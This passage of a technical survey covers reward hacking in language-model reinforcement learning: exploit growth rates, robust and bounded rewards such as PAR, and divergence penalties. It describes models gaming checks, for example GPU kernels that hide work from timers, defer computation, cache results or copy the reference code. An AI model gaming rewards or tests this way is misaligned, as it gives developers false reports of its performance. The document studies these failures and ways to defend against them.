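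The researchers built a neural version from TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, and tested it on six MuJoCo tasks. They corrupted 1% of the episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by up to 64. Under the strongest attack, ordinary TRPO failed on every task, while the filtered version performed as well as TRPO did without an attack. With a factor of 100, TRPO trained a simulated cheetah to run backwards. On the hardest task, TRPO withstood factors of up to 4 without a filter, and the filter caught large corruptions better than small ones.

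Later work applied this contamination model to *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a previously collected dataset. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses robust regression for linear environments. For a dataset of size $n$ with total corruption $\zeta$, *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves that corruption adds a performance loss on the order of $d\zeta/n$ in a linear environment with $d$ features, and that no algorithm can improve on this order. Assuming a fixed share of corrupted data is reasonable here because the new policy cannot change the dataset.

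Robust methods also exist for rewards that are heavy-tailed but correct on average. *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2023) studies actor-critic training, in which a critic estimates future rewards and the policy learns from those estimates. The critic skips any update whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold $b_t$, which grows with the step number $t$. If rewards have a finite moment of order $1+q$, for $q$ between 0 and 1, the critic's mean squared error falls as $T^{-q/(1+q)}$ after $T$ steps, or as about $T^{-q}$ under an extra condition on the features. The whole actor-critic method needs about $\varepsilon^{-4-2/q}$ samples to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. Halving the error therefore takes 64 times as much data when the variance is finite ($q = 1$) and 256 times as much when $q = 1/2$.

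In simulations of the critic with 256 states and Pareto noise of exponent 1.2, the ordinary method often failed badly, while the robust one converged. The motivating examples are search algorithm running times and wireless transmission delays, where rare, enormous values are real and the learner should eventually take them into account. The growing radius ensures that it does, but with $b_t = t$, one of the paper's settings, it also lets through an exploit with a score of 1,000 from roughly the thousandth step onwards.

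### How fast an exploit grows

In the setting of the filtered policy gradient, the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the episodes. A flawed reward model has no such limit, because it overscores the padded response D every time the policy writes it. If D makes up half of the responses, half of the episodes are corrupted.

For a policy with one adjustable score per response, the natural policy gradient has a simple form. Each update multiplies the probability of a response by $\exp(\eta A)$, where $\eta$ is the step size, and then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Let $p$ be the probability of the exploit, and suppose its advantage is larger than that of every other response by a gap $a$. Dividing the exploit's new probability by that of all other responses cancels the rescaling and gives

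$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\eta a}.$$

The log-odds of the exploit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, therefore rise by exactly $\eta a$ per update. Starting from $p_0$, the exploit reaches half of the responses after

$$n = \frac{1}{\eta a}\,\log\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

updates. From a probability of 0.0001, the log-odds must rise by 9.21. At 0.1 per update, this takes 92 updates. If the gap is 100 times larger, a single update is enough and takes the exploit to 69%.

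| Starting probability | Updates to one half at 0.1 each | Updates at 10 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 1 |
| 0.0001% | 138 | 2 |
| One in a billion | 207 | 3 |

If the other responses have different advantages, the rise lies between the values for the smallest and largest gaps. If all advantages are between $-c$ and $c$, the rise is at most $2\eta c$. Bounding the advantage therefore limits how fast the exploit grows, but its probability still approaches 1 as long as the gap remains positive.

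This growth depends on the scale but not on the baseline, because subtracting the same number from every advantage leaves the gap unchanged. The next table uses the earlier group of seven honest responses with scores from 1 to 7 and one exploit with a score of 1,000. The calculations use $\eta = 0.1$, a starting probability of 0.0001, and the exploit's lead over the average honest response, under the assumption that this lead stays constant.

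| Method | Lead in advantage | Updates to one half |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO (no division by the standard deviation) | 996 | 1 |
| Median and median absolute deviation | 498 | 1 |
| GRPO | 3.02 | about 30 |
| Median and bounded distances ($\kappa = 3$) | 1.86 | about 50 |

Ordinary GRPO normalisation already provides much of the delay. Bounded distances add about 20 updates to it, but their larger benefit is keeping the advantages of honest responses different from one another.

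The constant rise in log-odds is a fast case. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse a plain policy gradient for a policy that chooses between a good and a bad response. On average, the log-odds of the bad response change by only

$$\eta\, a\, p(1-p)$$

per update, because the policy has to sample a response before it can reinforce it. At $\eta a = 0.1$, an exploit that starts at 0.0001 would need about 100,000 updates to reach one half. It would spend the first 99,000 below 1%, then go from 10% to 50% in only about 130. A long quiet period is therefore no evidence that an exploit is harmless.

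Real language models probably fall between these two cases. They use the same parameters for every response, so reinforcing one padded answer also makes other padded answers more likely, including answers to different prompts.

### When the share does and does not grow

Rad and colleagues show that when an automatic check errs at random, the share of wrong responses still shrinks during training as long as the check passes correct responses more often than wrong ones. Under that condition, more noise only slows the improvement. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks, learning switched to unlearning at the point where the two pass rates were equal, as predicted. The result does not cover an exploit that passes every time.

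The rate at which a model exploits systematic reward errors can also stay flat during training. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 400 steps on 250 programming tasks with weak tests, using five random seeds. The rate of false passes was at its long-run level from the first few steps. It also stayed flat in one of two other model families and declined in the other, and continuing training to twice the length produced no growth. Almost half of the rewarded false passes in the Qwen runs were genuinely wrong programs, so the flat rate was not due only to overly strict tests. The models had already produced the same wrong outputs before training, which suggests that training selected existing mistakes rather than teaching new ones.

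One possible reason is that a false pass and a correct solution both receive a reward of 1. Rad and colleagues find that plain GRPO updates favour whichever of several equally good responses was most common at the start. If the same holds between a false pass and a correct solution, training should increase the share of whichever was more common at the start. Zhang limits the finding to small models, short tasks and short training runs.

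Exploits did take over in a much larger set of runs. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) did 325 training runs on LeetCode programming tasks with two known loopholes, and defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the responses used one. A policy that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach this point sooner. The learning rate, the order of the tasks and the number of responses per prompt all changed the onset, which also differed between runs with identical settings.

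The growth formula fits part of this. The starting probability enters only through its logarithm, so making an exploit 100 times rarer, from 1% to 0.01%, only doubles the delay. Halving $\eta$ or $a$ also doubles it, whatever the starting probability. The formula leaves out the order of the tasks, which turned out to be important. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for estimates from five actual runs of the larger model. They also used the simulator to choose an order of tasks that let training continue 96.6% longer before hacking took over.

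### When exploits capture a robust estimate

Estimators designed to ignore an exploit eventually fail as it spreads. The median of a group stays within the range of honest scores until half of the responses are exploits. With eight exploits out of 16 responses, it lies midway between an honest score and an exploit's score, and with nine it is an exploit's score.

Median-of-means gives way much earlier. In a group of 16 split into four blocks, one exploit with a score of 1,000 raises the average of its block by about 250. The median of four block averages is the midpoint of the middle two, so it moves far from the honest scores once two blocks contain an exploit. A block of $m$ responses has an even chance of containing one when

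$$1 - (1-p)^m = \tfrac12, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = 1 - 2^{-1/m}.$$

For blocks of four, this gives a share of 16%. At that share, at least two of the four blocks contain an exploit 69% of the time.

| Estimator | Share at which it is vulnerable | Updates from 0.01%, at 0.1 each |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 16 responses | 50% | 92 |
| 16 responses in 4 blocks | 15.9% | 75 |
| 64 responses in 4 blocks | 4.2% | 61 |
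| 1,000 responses in 25 blocks | 1.7% | 52 |

The last row gives the number of blocks the geometric median-of-means requires for $\delta$ = 0.1%. Larger blocks make better use of honest data but are more likely to contain an exploit. These thresholds apply when one exploit is extreme enough to dominate a block average, so clipping each response first would raise them.

The robust block centres in RoVR-GSPO are harder for exploits to capture. By the counting rule of Li and colleagues, four blocks of four can tolerate seven exploits if four fill one block and each of the other blocks contains one. But the guarantee can fail with only four exploits, or 25% of the group, if two blocks contain two each.

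After capture, the exploits keep their lead and bounded distances lose their main advantage. Suppose nine of the 16 responses are exploits and the reference has moved to 1,000. With $\kappa = 3$, honest scores from 1 to 7 all map to almost exactly −3, so the policy can no longer learn which honest answers are better. The exploits still lead by about 1.5 after scaling.

Bounded distances help most during a limited period. When the exploit's share of responses is 1%, only 15% of groups of 16 contain an exploiting response, and the rest produce normal advantages under any method. When the share reaches 10%, 81% of groups contain at least one. If the exploit's log-odds rise by 0.1 per update, its share takes about 46 updates to grow from 1% to 50%, the point at which exploiting responses begin to determine the median.

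### What the extra time is worth

Bounding the influence of each response gives developers time to notice an exploit and intervene. When an exploit appears in 1% of responses, someone who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing it. If its log-odds rise by 0.1 per update, it takes another 46 updates to make up half of the output. If they rise by 10, the exploit can go from 0.01% of responses to a majority in one update, before anyone is likely to have read an example.

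The time is useless if developers watch only the proxy reward, which improves throughout. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses two signals together to date the onset of hacking: a growing gap between the proxy reward and a cleaner reward, and the spread of the shortcut among high-scoring responses. In its experiments, exploits based on tone or particular words appeared early, and self-praise appeared later. A single inspection at a fixed point in training could easily miss some of them.

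A delay helps more if training ends before the exploit becomes common. After 50 updates at 0.1 each, an exploit that started with a 0.01% share has grown to only 1.5%. A KL penalty can also stop the growth at a level that depends on the size of the reward. The benefit lasts longer when the policy cannot increase the corruption by changing its behaviour, as with a fixed dataset, a small group of malicious raters whose share of the feedback stays constant, or scoring noise that is random each time. In these settings, the guarantees for robust gradients apply if their other assumptions hold.

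Discarding an exploit can work better than capping its influence, because a capped exploit is still reinforced. If the filter removes the exploit from every batch, training does not directly increase its share of the samples. This helps keep the exploit rare, which the filter depends on. The method works only if the exploit stands out from the start of training, and the filter may also discard the first correct answers to a hard problem.

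A policy can also approach an exploit gradually, as in the experiment by Kwa and colleagues with the word "the". A response that used the word slightly more often than its neighbours would hardly have looked like an outlier, and each update would have made the word more frequent in the typical response.

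## Bounding the reward itself

Bounded advantages and clipped gradients limit the effect of reward scores on training without changing the scores. Developers can also limit each score before computing advantages.

Bounding every score rules out catastrophic Goodhart, since the average proxy reward cannot exceed the bound. Ordinary exploits remain possible because they only need to score higher than honest responses.

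### How common a bounded exploit can become

The KL-penalised optimum multiplies the base probability of each response by $\exp(U/\beta)$. If all scores lie in a range of width $R$, the factors for two responses can differ by at most $\exp(R/\beta)$. Let $p$ be the probability of all exploits together under the base policy, and $p^*$ their probability under the optimum. Then

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{R/\beta}.$$

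The two sides are equal when every exploit has the highest possible score and every other response has the lowest. The table shows this worst case for $R = 1$.

| Exploits under the base policy | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1.5% | 69% | 99.998% |
| One in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| One in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% | 33% |

A policy trained with $\beta = 0.1$ rarely uses an exploit whose base probability is one in a million, but with $\beta = 0.05$ it does almost nothing else. If honest responses score 0.5, the exploit's lead is only 0.5, so $\beta$ can be half as large for the same protection.

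Only the ratio $R/\beta$ matters here, so dividing all rewards by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten. A cap, by contrast, lowers only the scores above it. Suppose honest responses score between 0 and 1 and a one-in-a-million exploit scores 10. Without a cap, keeping the exploit's probability near 2% requires $\beta = 1$, which makes an honest response that scores 1 only 2.7 times more likely relative to one that scores 0. With a cap at 1, $\beta = 0.1$ also keeps the exploit near 2%, and that factor rises to 22,000.

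Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, prove a related limit on the whole policy. If rewards lie between 0 and $B$, the divergence of the optimum from the base policy is at most of order $B/\beta$. This follows because the divergence equals $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U]/\beta - \log Z$, where the first term is at most $B/\beta$ and $\log Z$ cannot be negative. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 10 nats, while a policy that produced only the one-in-a-million exploit would have a divergence of 13.8 nats.

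They also find the reward within the range that gives users the highest average utility. For each prompt, it assigns $B$ to every response whose utility is above a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold equals the average utility of the resulting policy. In their example, a base policy gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time, and a user values a slanted answer at 1 and a neutral one at 2. At $\beta = 1$, using these values as the reward produces neutral answers only 23% of the time. Rewards of 0 for slanted answers and 3 for neutral ones raise that to 69%.

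The result assumes that the threshold is applied to the user's real utilities. If it is applied to a reward model's scores instead, a response that exploits the model's errors to score above the threshold gets the full $B$, just as a false pass on an automatic check would.

### Transforms that bound a score

Fu and colleagues compared several ways of transforming a reward model's score $r$. Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the running mean and standard deviation of the scores during training, and $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response that the policy generated before reinforcement learning.

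| Transform | Reward used in training | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard ceiling | $\min(r, c)$ | none | $c$ |
| Running standardisation | $(r-\mu)/s$ | none | none |
| Running clip | $r$, limited to $[\mu - s,\ \mu + s]$ | moves with $\mu$ and $s$ | moves with $\mu$ and $s$ |
| Min-max | $(r - r_{\min})/(r_{\max} - r_{\min})$, with running extremes | 0 | 1 |
| Log-sigmoid | $\log \sigma(r - r^{0.85}_{\text{ref}})$ | none | 0 |
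| PAR | $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0 | 1 |

The log-sigmoid version uses the estimated 85th percentile of the reference responses' scores as its reference point. It flattens out for high scores but falls almost linearly for low ones.

Fu and colleagues propose the last method, *Preference as Reward* (PAR). Its reward is the sigmoid of $r - r_{\text{ref}}$, the difference between the reward model's scores for the response and a reference response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this is the probability that the response beats the reference. They average it over several references, ten by default. Subtracting the reference score matters because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Early in training the policy writes responses much like the references, so $r - r_{\text{ref}}$ is near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest.

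If the adequate answer B from the earlier four-response example is the reference, PAR gives B a reward of 0.50, the good answer C 0.73, and the padded answer D 0.9997. D still ranks first, but its lead over C falls from 7 points to 0.27. At $\beta = 0.1$, the KL-penalised optimum then multiplies D's odds relative to C by about 15, compared with $e^{70}$ under the raw scores.

### PAR against the alternatives

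The main experiment, which included the collapsed PPO run described earlier, used Gemma2-2B and about 33,000 training examples from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and trained a reward model that ranked about 70% of the test pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one pass through the prompts with $\beta = 0.005$.

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of everyday instructions. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for judges' tendency to prefer longer answers. MT-Bench scores two-turn conversations from 0 to 10.

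| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Running standardisation | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Running clip | 0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

The gap between PAR and min-max is much smaller than the gap between either and the running clip. It widened during a second pass through the data, when the win rate under min-max declined and PAR's stayed high. In separate runs, capping the raw reward at a fixed value also reduced hacking, as did raising $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.1.

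Bounding the reward in the wrong place worked poorly. An uncentred sigmoid, $\sigma(r)$, gave much lower win rates than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference. Another version, which rose most steeply three points above the reference, learned slowly at first and then led to hacking. The reward model's scores became unreliable long before they looked extreme, which helps explain these results. Its preference for the policy's answers tracked the judge's win rate only until that preference reached about 0.8, which corresponds to a lead of just 1.4 points over the reference.

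Fu and colleagues say that PAR hardly improves the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is keeping quality high for longer, so developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

### Why the running clip may have failed

The limit $\exp(R/\beta)$ cannot explain PAR's success, because at $\beta = 0.005$ it is $e^{200}$, which would let practically any exploit take over. The formulas suggest that PAR's success may instead depend on how much a policy still gains from scoring one more point after its scores have risen, but this is an inference that Fu and colleagues did not test.

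The table gives that gain for a response one point above the policy's current average. These values hold if scores keep a standard deviation of 1, the running mean tracks the policy's average, and the extremes in the min-max formula lie three points below the original average and three above the current one. The log-sigmoid reference is one point above the ordinary reference, at roughly the 85th percentile.

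| Policy's average lead over the reference | Running clip | Min-max | Log-sigmoid | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |

As exploits spread, they raise the running mean and the clip's window moves up with it. Scores that were once above the ceiling then fall inside the window, so the reward for further exploitation never shrinks. PAR's reference stays fixed at the initial policy, so the gain shrinks as the policy's lead over the reference grows, and the KL penalty eventually outweighs it. At $\beta = 0.005$, one more point under PAR offsets the penalty on up to 0.84 nats of divergence when the average lead is 5, and on less than 0.006 nats when it is 10. Under the running clip, one more point always offsets the penalty on 200 nats.

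This would also explain why running standardisation failed, and why min-max, whose gain shrinks slowly, held up for one pass but not for two. It does not explain why the log-sigmoid did worse than min-max. One possible reason is that very low scores still produce very large negative rewards, which make it harder for PPO's second network, the critic, to learn. Freezing the clip's window at its starting position would be a fair test of the whole explanation, and would also show whether a window of one standard deviation is too narrow.

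PAR protects against escalation, but a policy that jumps straight from ordinary answers to an exploit can still gain almost 0.5 in reward. At this $\beta$, that offsets the penalty on nearly 100 nats of KL divergence.

### A weaker effect under GRPO

In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues trained four models on dialogues about everyday help, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. Under PPO with the unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero and Llama3.1-8B's fell sharply, while both models remained stable with PAR. Qwen3-4B did not collapse under either reward.

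Under GRPO the differences were much smaller. Both rewards were stable with Gemma2-2B, and both showed mild hacking late in training with Gemma2-9B. With Llama3.1-8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% under the unshaped reward, but only to about 62% under PAR. Direct preference optimisation, which uses no separate reward model, reached 74%. With Qwen3-4B, the unshaped reward finished slightly ahead of PAR, at 84% against 81%.

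Fu and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to GRPO's lack of a critic, since they think PAR helps largely by keeping the critic stable. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably also contributes, because it already limits extreme advantages and partly undoes the sigmoid's flattening. For example, if five responses score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 points above the reference, their PAR rewards all lie between 0.993 and 0.9999, but dividing by their small standard deviation enlarges the differences again. The highest scorer gets an advantage of 0.81, compared with 1.41 from the raw scores.

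### Penalising large scores when training the reward model

Developers can also discourage extreme scores while training the reward model. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) traces over-optimisation to internal representations whose sizes vary too much between responses. It proposes *batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation*, which pushes the rewards in each training batch to sum to zero. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss does almost nothing to constrain that sum.

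With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the method improved accuracy on difficult preference comparisons by more than five percentage points. In reinforcement learning, it cut response length by 40% and raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7%.

The method makes extreme scores less likely but does not rule them out, because scores of +1,000 and −1,000 also sum to zero and the penalty applies only to text in the comparison data. Fu and colleagues tried a related penalty, a squared (L2) term in the reward model's loss, and the resulting policy won 0% of comparisons. Averaging the weights of five reward models produced a policy that won 60.7%.

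### Speed-up rewards for GPU kernels

A GPU kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor. Several groups train language models to write faster kernels. The natural reward is the speed-up, the running time of a reference implementation divided by that of the new kernel. This ratio has no upper limit, so a faulty measurement can produce an arbitrarily large error in the reward. Most of this research uses KernelBench, a benchmark of 250 tasks with reference code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library.

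#### Exploits with extreme and ordinary scores

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports four kinds of exploit. In the first, kernels ran their work on additional streams (queues of GPU operations) that the timer did not track. Of the 250 generated implementations, 82 did this, and the apparent overall speed-up was 18-fold. In the second, kernels returned an object that postponed the calculation until the correctness check, after the timer had stopped. In the third, they reduced the batch size or another setting of the task. In the fourth, they stored old results and returned them when a new input had the same memory address.

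The same project used median-of-means for its timings. Li and colleagues measured each kernel for 30 minutes, which gave between tens of thousands and a million runs, and split the results into seven blocks. If a speed-up exceeded 3, or twice the previous record, they repeated the measurement on another GPU and accepted it only if the two agreed to within 10%. These precautions reduce random timing noise, but a kernel whose work is hidden from the timer gets the same false reading on every run, so median-of-means can't remove the error. The remedy for this exploit was a timer that waits for all streams to finish.

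Li and colleagues also smoothed the reward:

$$r_{\text{smooth}} = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{r - \mu}{\sigma},\, -1.5,\, 1.5\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards. They chose 1.5 because they consider a 1.5-fold speed-up a significant achievement. The formula, however, places the limit 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, which could be any speed-up at all.

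The clip's effect depends on which rewards are used to compute $\mu$ and $\sigma$, because GRPO normalises the clipped rewards again within each group. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the same group, as in the earlier example of seven honest responses and an exploit scoring 1,000, the clip lowers the exploit's standardised reward from 2.65 to 1.5, and the second normalisation returns it to 2.65. If they come from a much larger set of rewards, the clip acts as a cap on the speed-up, and its effect remains after the second normalisation.

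No cap can separate real speed-ups from false ones. One legitimate CUDA-L1 kernel was 64 times faster than the reference, well above the false 18-fold speed-up, because it replaced a full matrix multiplication with a much simpler calculation. The final system's speed-ups had a mean of 3.12, a median of 1.42 and a maximum of 120, so real speed-ups also have a long upper tail.

Other exploits earn ordinary scores. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) gave each correct kernel a score of 0.3 plus its speed-up, with no cap and no KL penalty. In early experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the policy often copied the PyTorch reference, or wrapped its own code in a construct that fell back on the reference when that code failed. A copy should run at about the reference's speed and so score about 1.3. If the other 15 kernels in a group of 16 all fail, normalising scores within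 the group gives the copy an advantage of 3.9, the same as if it had scored 1,000. Baronio and colleagues blame this normalisation for reinforcing the copies so strongly.

A cap would not have helped, since a legitimate kernel of average speed also receives 1.3. They switched to a stronger 32-billion-parameter model, which wrote more correct kernels of its own, and gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. The stricter rule was necessary because even the stronger model sometimes rewrote only the easy operations and left the compute-heavy ones to PyTorch. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six types of exploit, and several are similar: a kernel that only copies its input, one whose output the program doesn't use, and one that the program never runs. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) describes another problem, "lazy optimization", where training favours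 trivially correct kernels over meaningful speed-ups.

#### Milestones instead of raw speed-ups

In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest comparison of a bounded and an unbounded speed-up reward. In the bounded version, an incorrect kernel gets −1 and a correct one gets 1. The reward rises to 2 if the kernel's running time is more than 5% shorter than ordinary PyTorch's, and to 3 if it is also more than 5% shorter than that of torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. They also trained an unbounded version, in which a correct kernel's reward was its raw speed-up over torch.compile.

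| Reward | Correct kernels | Faster than torch.compile | Average speed-up over torch.compile (geometric mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw speed-up | 96.8% | 60.4% | 1.25 |
| Milestones | 98.8% | 96.8% | 2.11 |

The milestone reward gives no extra credit for a kernel that is twice as fast as torch.compile, yet it produced much faster kernels. Dai and colleagues explain that some operations are far easier to speed up than others, so raw speedup ratios favour easy tasks and give outliers too much weight.

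This is good evidence for a bounded reward as a training signal, but weaker evidence about exploits, because the comparison measures the speed of the kernels rather than how often the policy cheated. The system prevented cheating in other ways, by locking the test scripts, blocking calls to PyTorch's own implementations and synchronising the timer properly. The bound may also explain only part of the improvement, because the milestones, unlike the raw ratio, use a second baseline and ignore small differences.

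#### Caps in 2026

Two later systems cap the logarithm of the speed-up $S$. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, give 0.4 for compiling, 1.0 for a correct result, and up to 1.5 for speed:

$$\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 S)^2,\; 1.5\big).$$

The speed term reaches its limit at a four-fold speed-up. The paper reports that typical speed-ups in training stay well below this cap, and that results depend little on its exact value. The first finding largely explains the second, because the cap seldom applies. The test suggests that the cap does little harm, but it doesn't show how the cap would perform against an exploit.

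The curve also gets steeper as the speed-up increases, whereas PAR's gradually flattens. Going from no speed-up to a two-fold speed-up earns 0.375, and going from two-fold to four-fold earns another 1.125. A false reading of 4 therefore earns the full bonus, which is four times what a real two-fold improvement earns.

*Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (Mahmud, Ahmed and Jannesari, 2026) limits $\log_2 S$ to between −0.5 and 4, so the reward stops growing at a 16-fold speed-up. It adds a score that a small neural network computes from features of the code, such as its memory access patterns and number of operations. The network's last layer is linear and its output has no set limit, so the total reward is unbounded even though the speed term is bounded. The paper also sets the KL penalty to zero, as in Kevin. With $\beta = 0$, the limit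 $\exp(R/\beta)$ is infinite, so even a fully bounded reward can slow an exploit's growth but not limit how common it becomes.

*MusaCoder* (2026) is stricter and treats an anomalous speed-up as a failure. Under a cap, a kernel with a false 18-fold speed-up would still earn as much as the best legitimate kernel, but under this rule it earns no bonus. The rule's weakness is that the genuine 64-fold improvement looks just as anomalous until someone examines the code.

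## Different penalties and pessimistic rewards as alternatives

A cap lowers every score above it, whether the response is good or an exploit. Some researchers instead leave the scores unchanged and change the penalty so that it is larger when training makes a rare response common. Others lower or down-weight a score when they have a specific reason to doubt it. Most of these methods use information that a robust mean of the scores lacks.

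### Rényi and chi-squared penalties

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$. It therefore hardly registers a response that has become a billion times more common but still makes up only a thousandth of the output. The *Rényi divergence* of order $\alpha > 1$ averages a power of the ratio instead:

$$D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \frac{1}{\alpha-1}\,\log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right)^{\alpha}\right].$$

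The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ falls to 1 and never decreases as $\alpha$ rises. The *chi-squared divergence* is $\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^2] - 1$, so $D_2 = \log(1+\chi^2)$.

The earlier Pareto construction shows the difference. It raises the mean from 1.5 to about 16.5 by making values above a threshold $t$ more common.

| $t$ | KL (nats) | Rényi, order 2 (nats) |
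|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 11.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 13.8 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

Under KL the most extreme exploits are the cheapest, and under order 2 they are the most expensive. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a general limit for any reward with a finite standard deviation $\sigma$ under the base policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le \sigma\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

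Raising the Pareto mean by 15 requires a chi-squared divergence of at least 300, however the policy does it.

The optimal policies differ too. In their work on sub-Weibull rewards, Zhang and colleagues prove that the highest average reward within a given Rényi divergence comes from

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\big(U(y) - t\big)_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $(z)_+$ is $z$ if positive and 0 otherwise, and the threshold $t$ makes the policy use its whole allowance. (A large enough allowance lets the policy produce only top-scoring responses.) Suppose $t = 0$. A score of 1,000 then multiplies a response's probability 1,000 times as much as a score of 1 at order 2, and 2.2 times as much at order 10. Under a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, the factor would be $e^{999}$.

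Changing the penalty is closely related to reshaping the reward. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), using a chi-squared penalty with reward $U$ gives the same optimum as using a KL penalty with the reward $\beta\log\big(1 + (U-\lambda)/2\beta\big)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant for each prompt. The transformed reward has no upper bound, but the logarithm turns a power-law tail into an exponential one.

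Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added the chi-squared penalty to direct preference optimisation by changing one line of the method. Their guarantee against over-optimisation requires the data to cover one good policy well, rather than every candidate policy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, many regularisers other than KL have appeared in research and then disappeared in the next model iteration.

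### A guarantee about the proxy reward

The main theorem of Zhang and colleagues on this subject covers rewards that are sub-Weibull with parameter $\theta$ under the base policy. If $K$ is the scale of the reward's deviations from its base average, then for any policy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U] \le K\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + c_{\alpha,\theta}\big]^{1/\theta} + 2\Big).$$

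A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence therefore keeps the proxy reward from growing without limit, even for the heavy tails with $\theta < 1$, where a limit on KL does not. But the bound is very loose. For $\theta = 1/4$ and $\alpha = 2$, the constants in the proof make it about 12 million times $K$ even when the policy has not changed. The Cauchy-Schwarz bound is zero in that case and also covers power laws with finite variance, although it grows faster at large divergences.

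The theorem also assumes a fixed limit on the divergence. If developers instead subtract $\beta D_\alpha$ from the reward, an unbounded heavy-tailed reward can still outweigh the penalty. In the Pareto example, a policy that produces only values above 10,000 has an average reward of 15,000 but a Rényi divergence of only 27.6 nats at every order. Its chi-squared divergence is about a trillion because the formula doesn't take a logarithm. With a chi-squared penalty and $\beta = 1$, the best policy raises the average reward by only 0.375.

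More importantly, the theorem bounds the proxy reward $U$ and not the true utility $V$. The chi-squared optimum shows what can happen to $V$. If the penalty is strong enough that no response's probability falls to zero, the optimum multiplies each base probability by $1 + (U - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[U])/2\beta$. Average true utility then changes by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}(V, U)}{2\beta}.$$

This protects well against exploits that are rare under the base policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, an exploit with a lead of 1.4 points rises in probability from one in a million to only eight in a million, whereas the KL optimum would produce it half the time. The protection fails when exploits are already common enough to make the covariance negative. In the four-response example, the covariance is −2.5, and average true utility falls from 1.5 to 0.875 at $\beta = 2$.

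Applying Cauchy-Schwarz to the error $X$ gives a limit that does concern true utility. Even if errors depend on quality, the average error can rise by at most the standard deviation of $X$ under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. To use this limit, developers would need to know that standard deviation, and a sample that misses the rare exploits will underestimate it.

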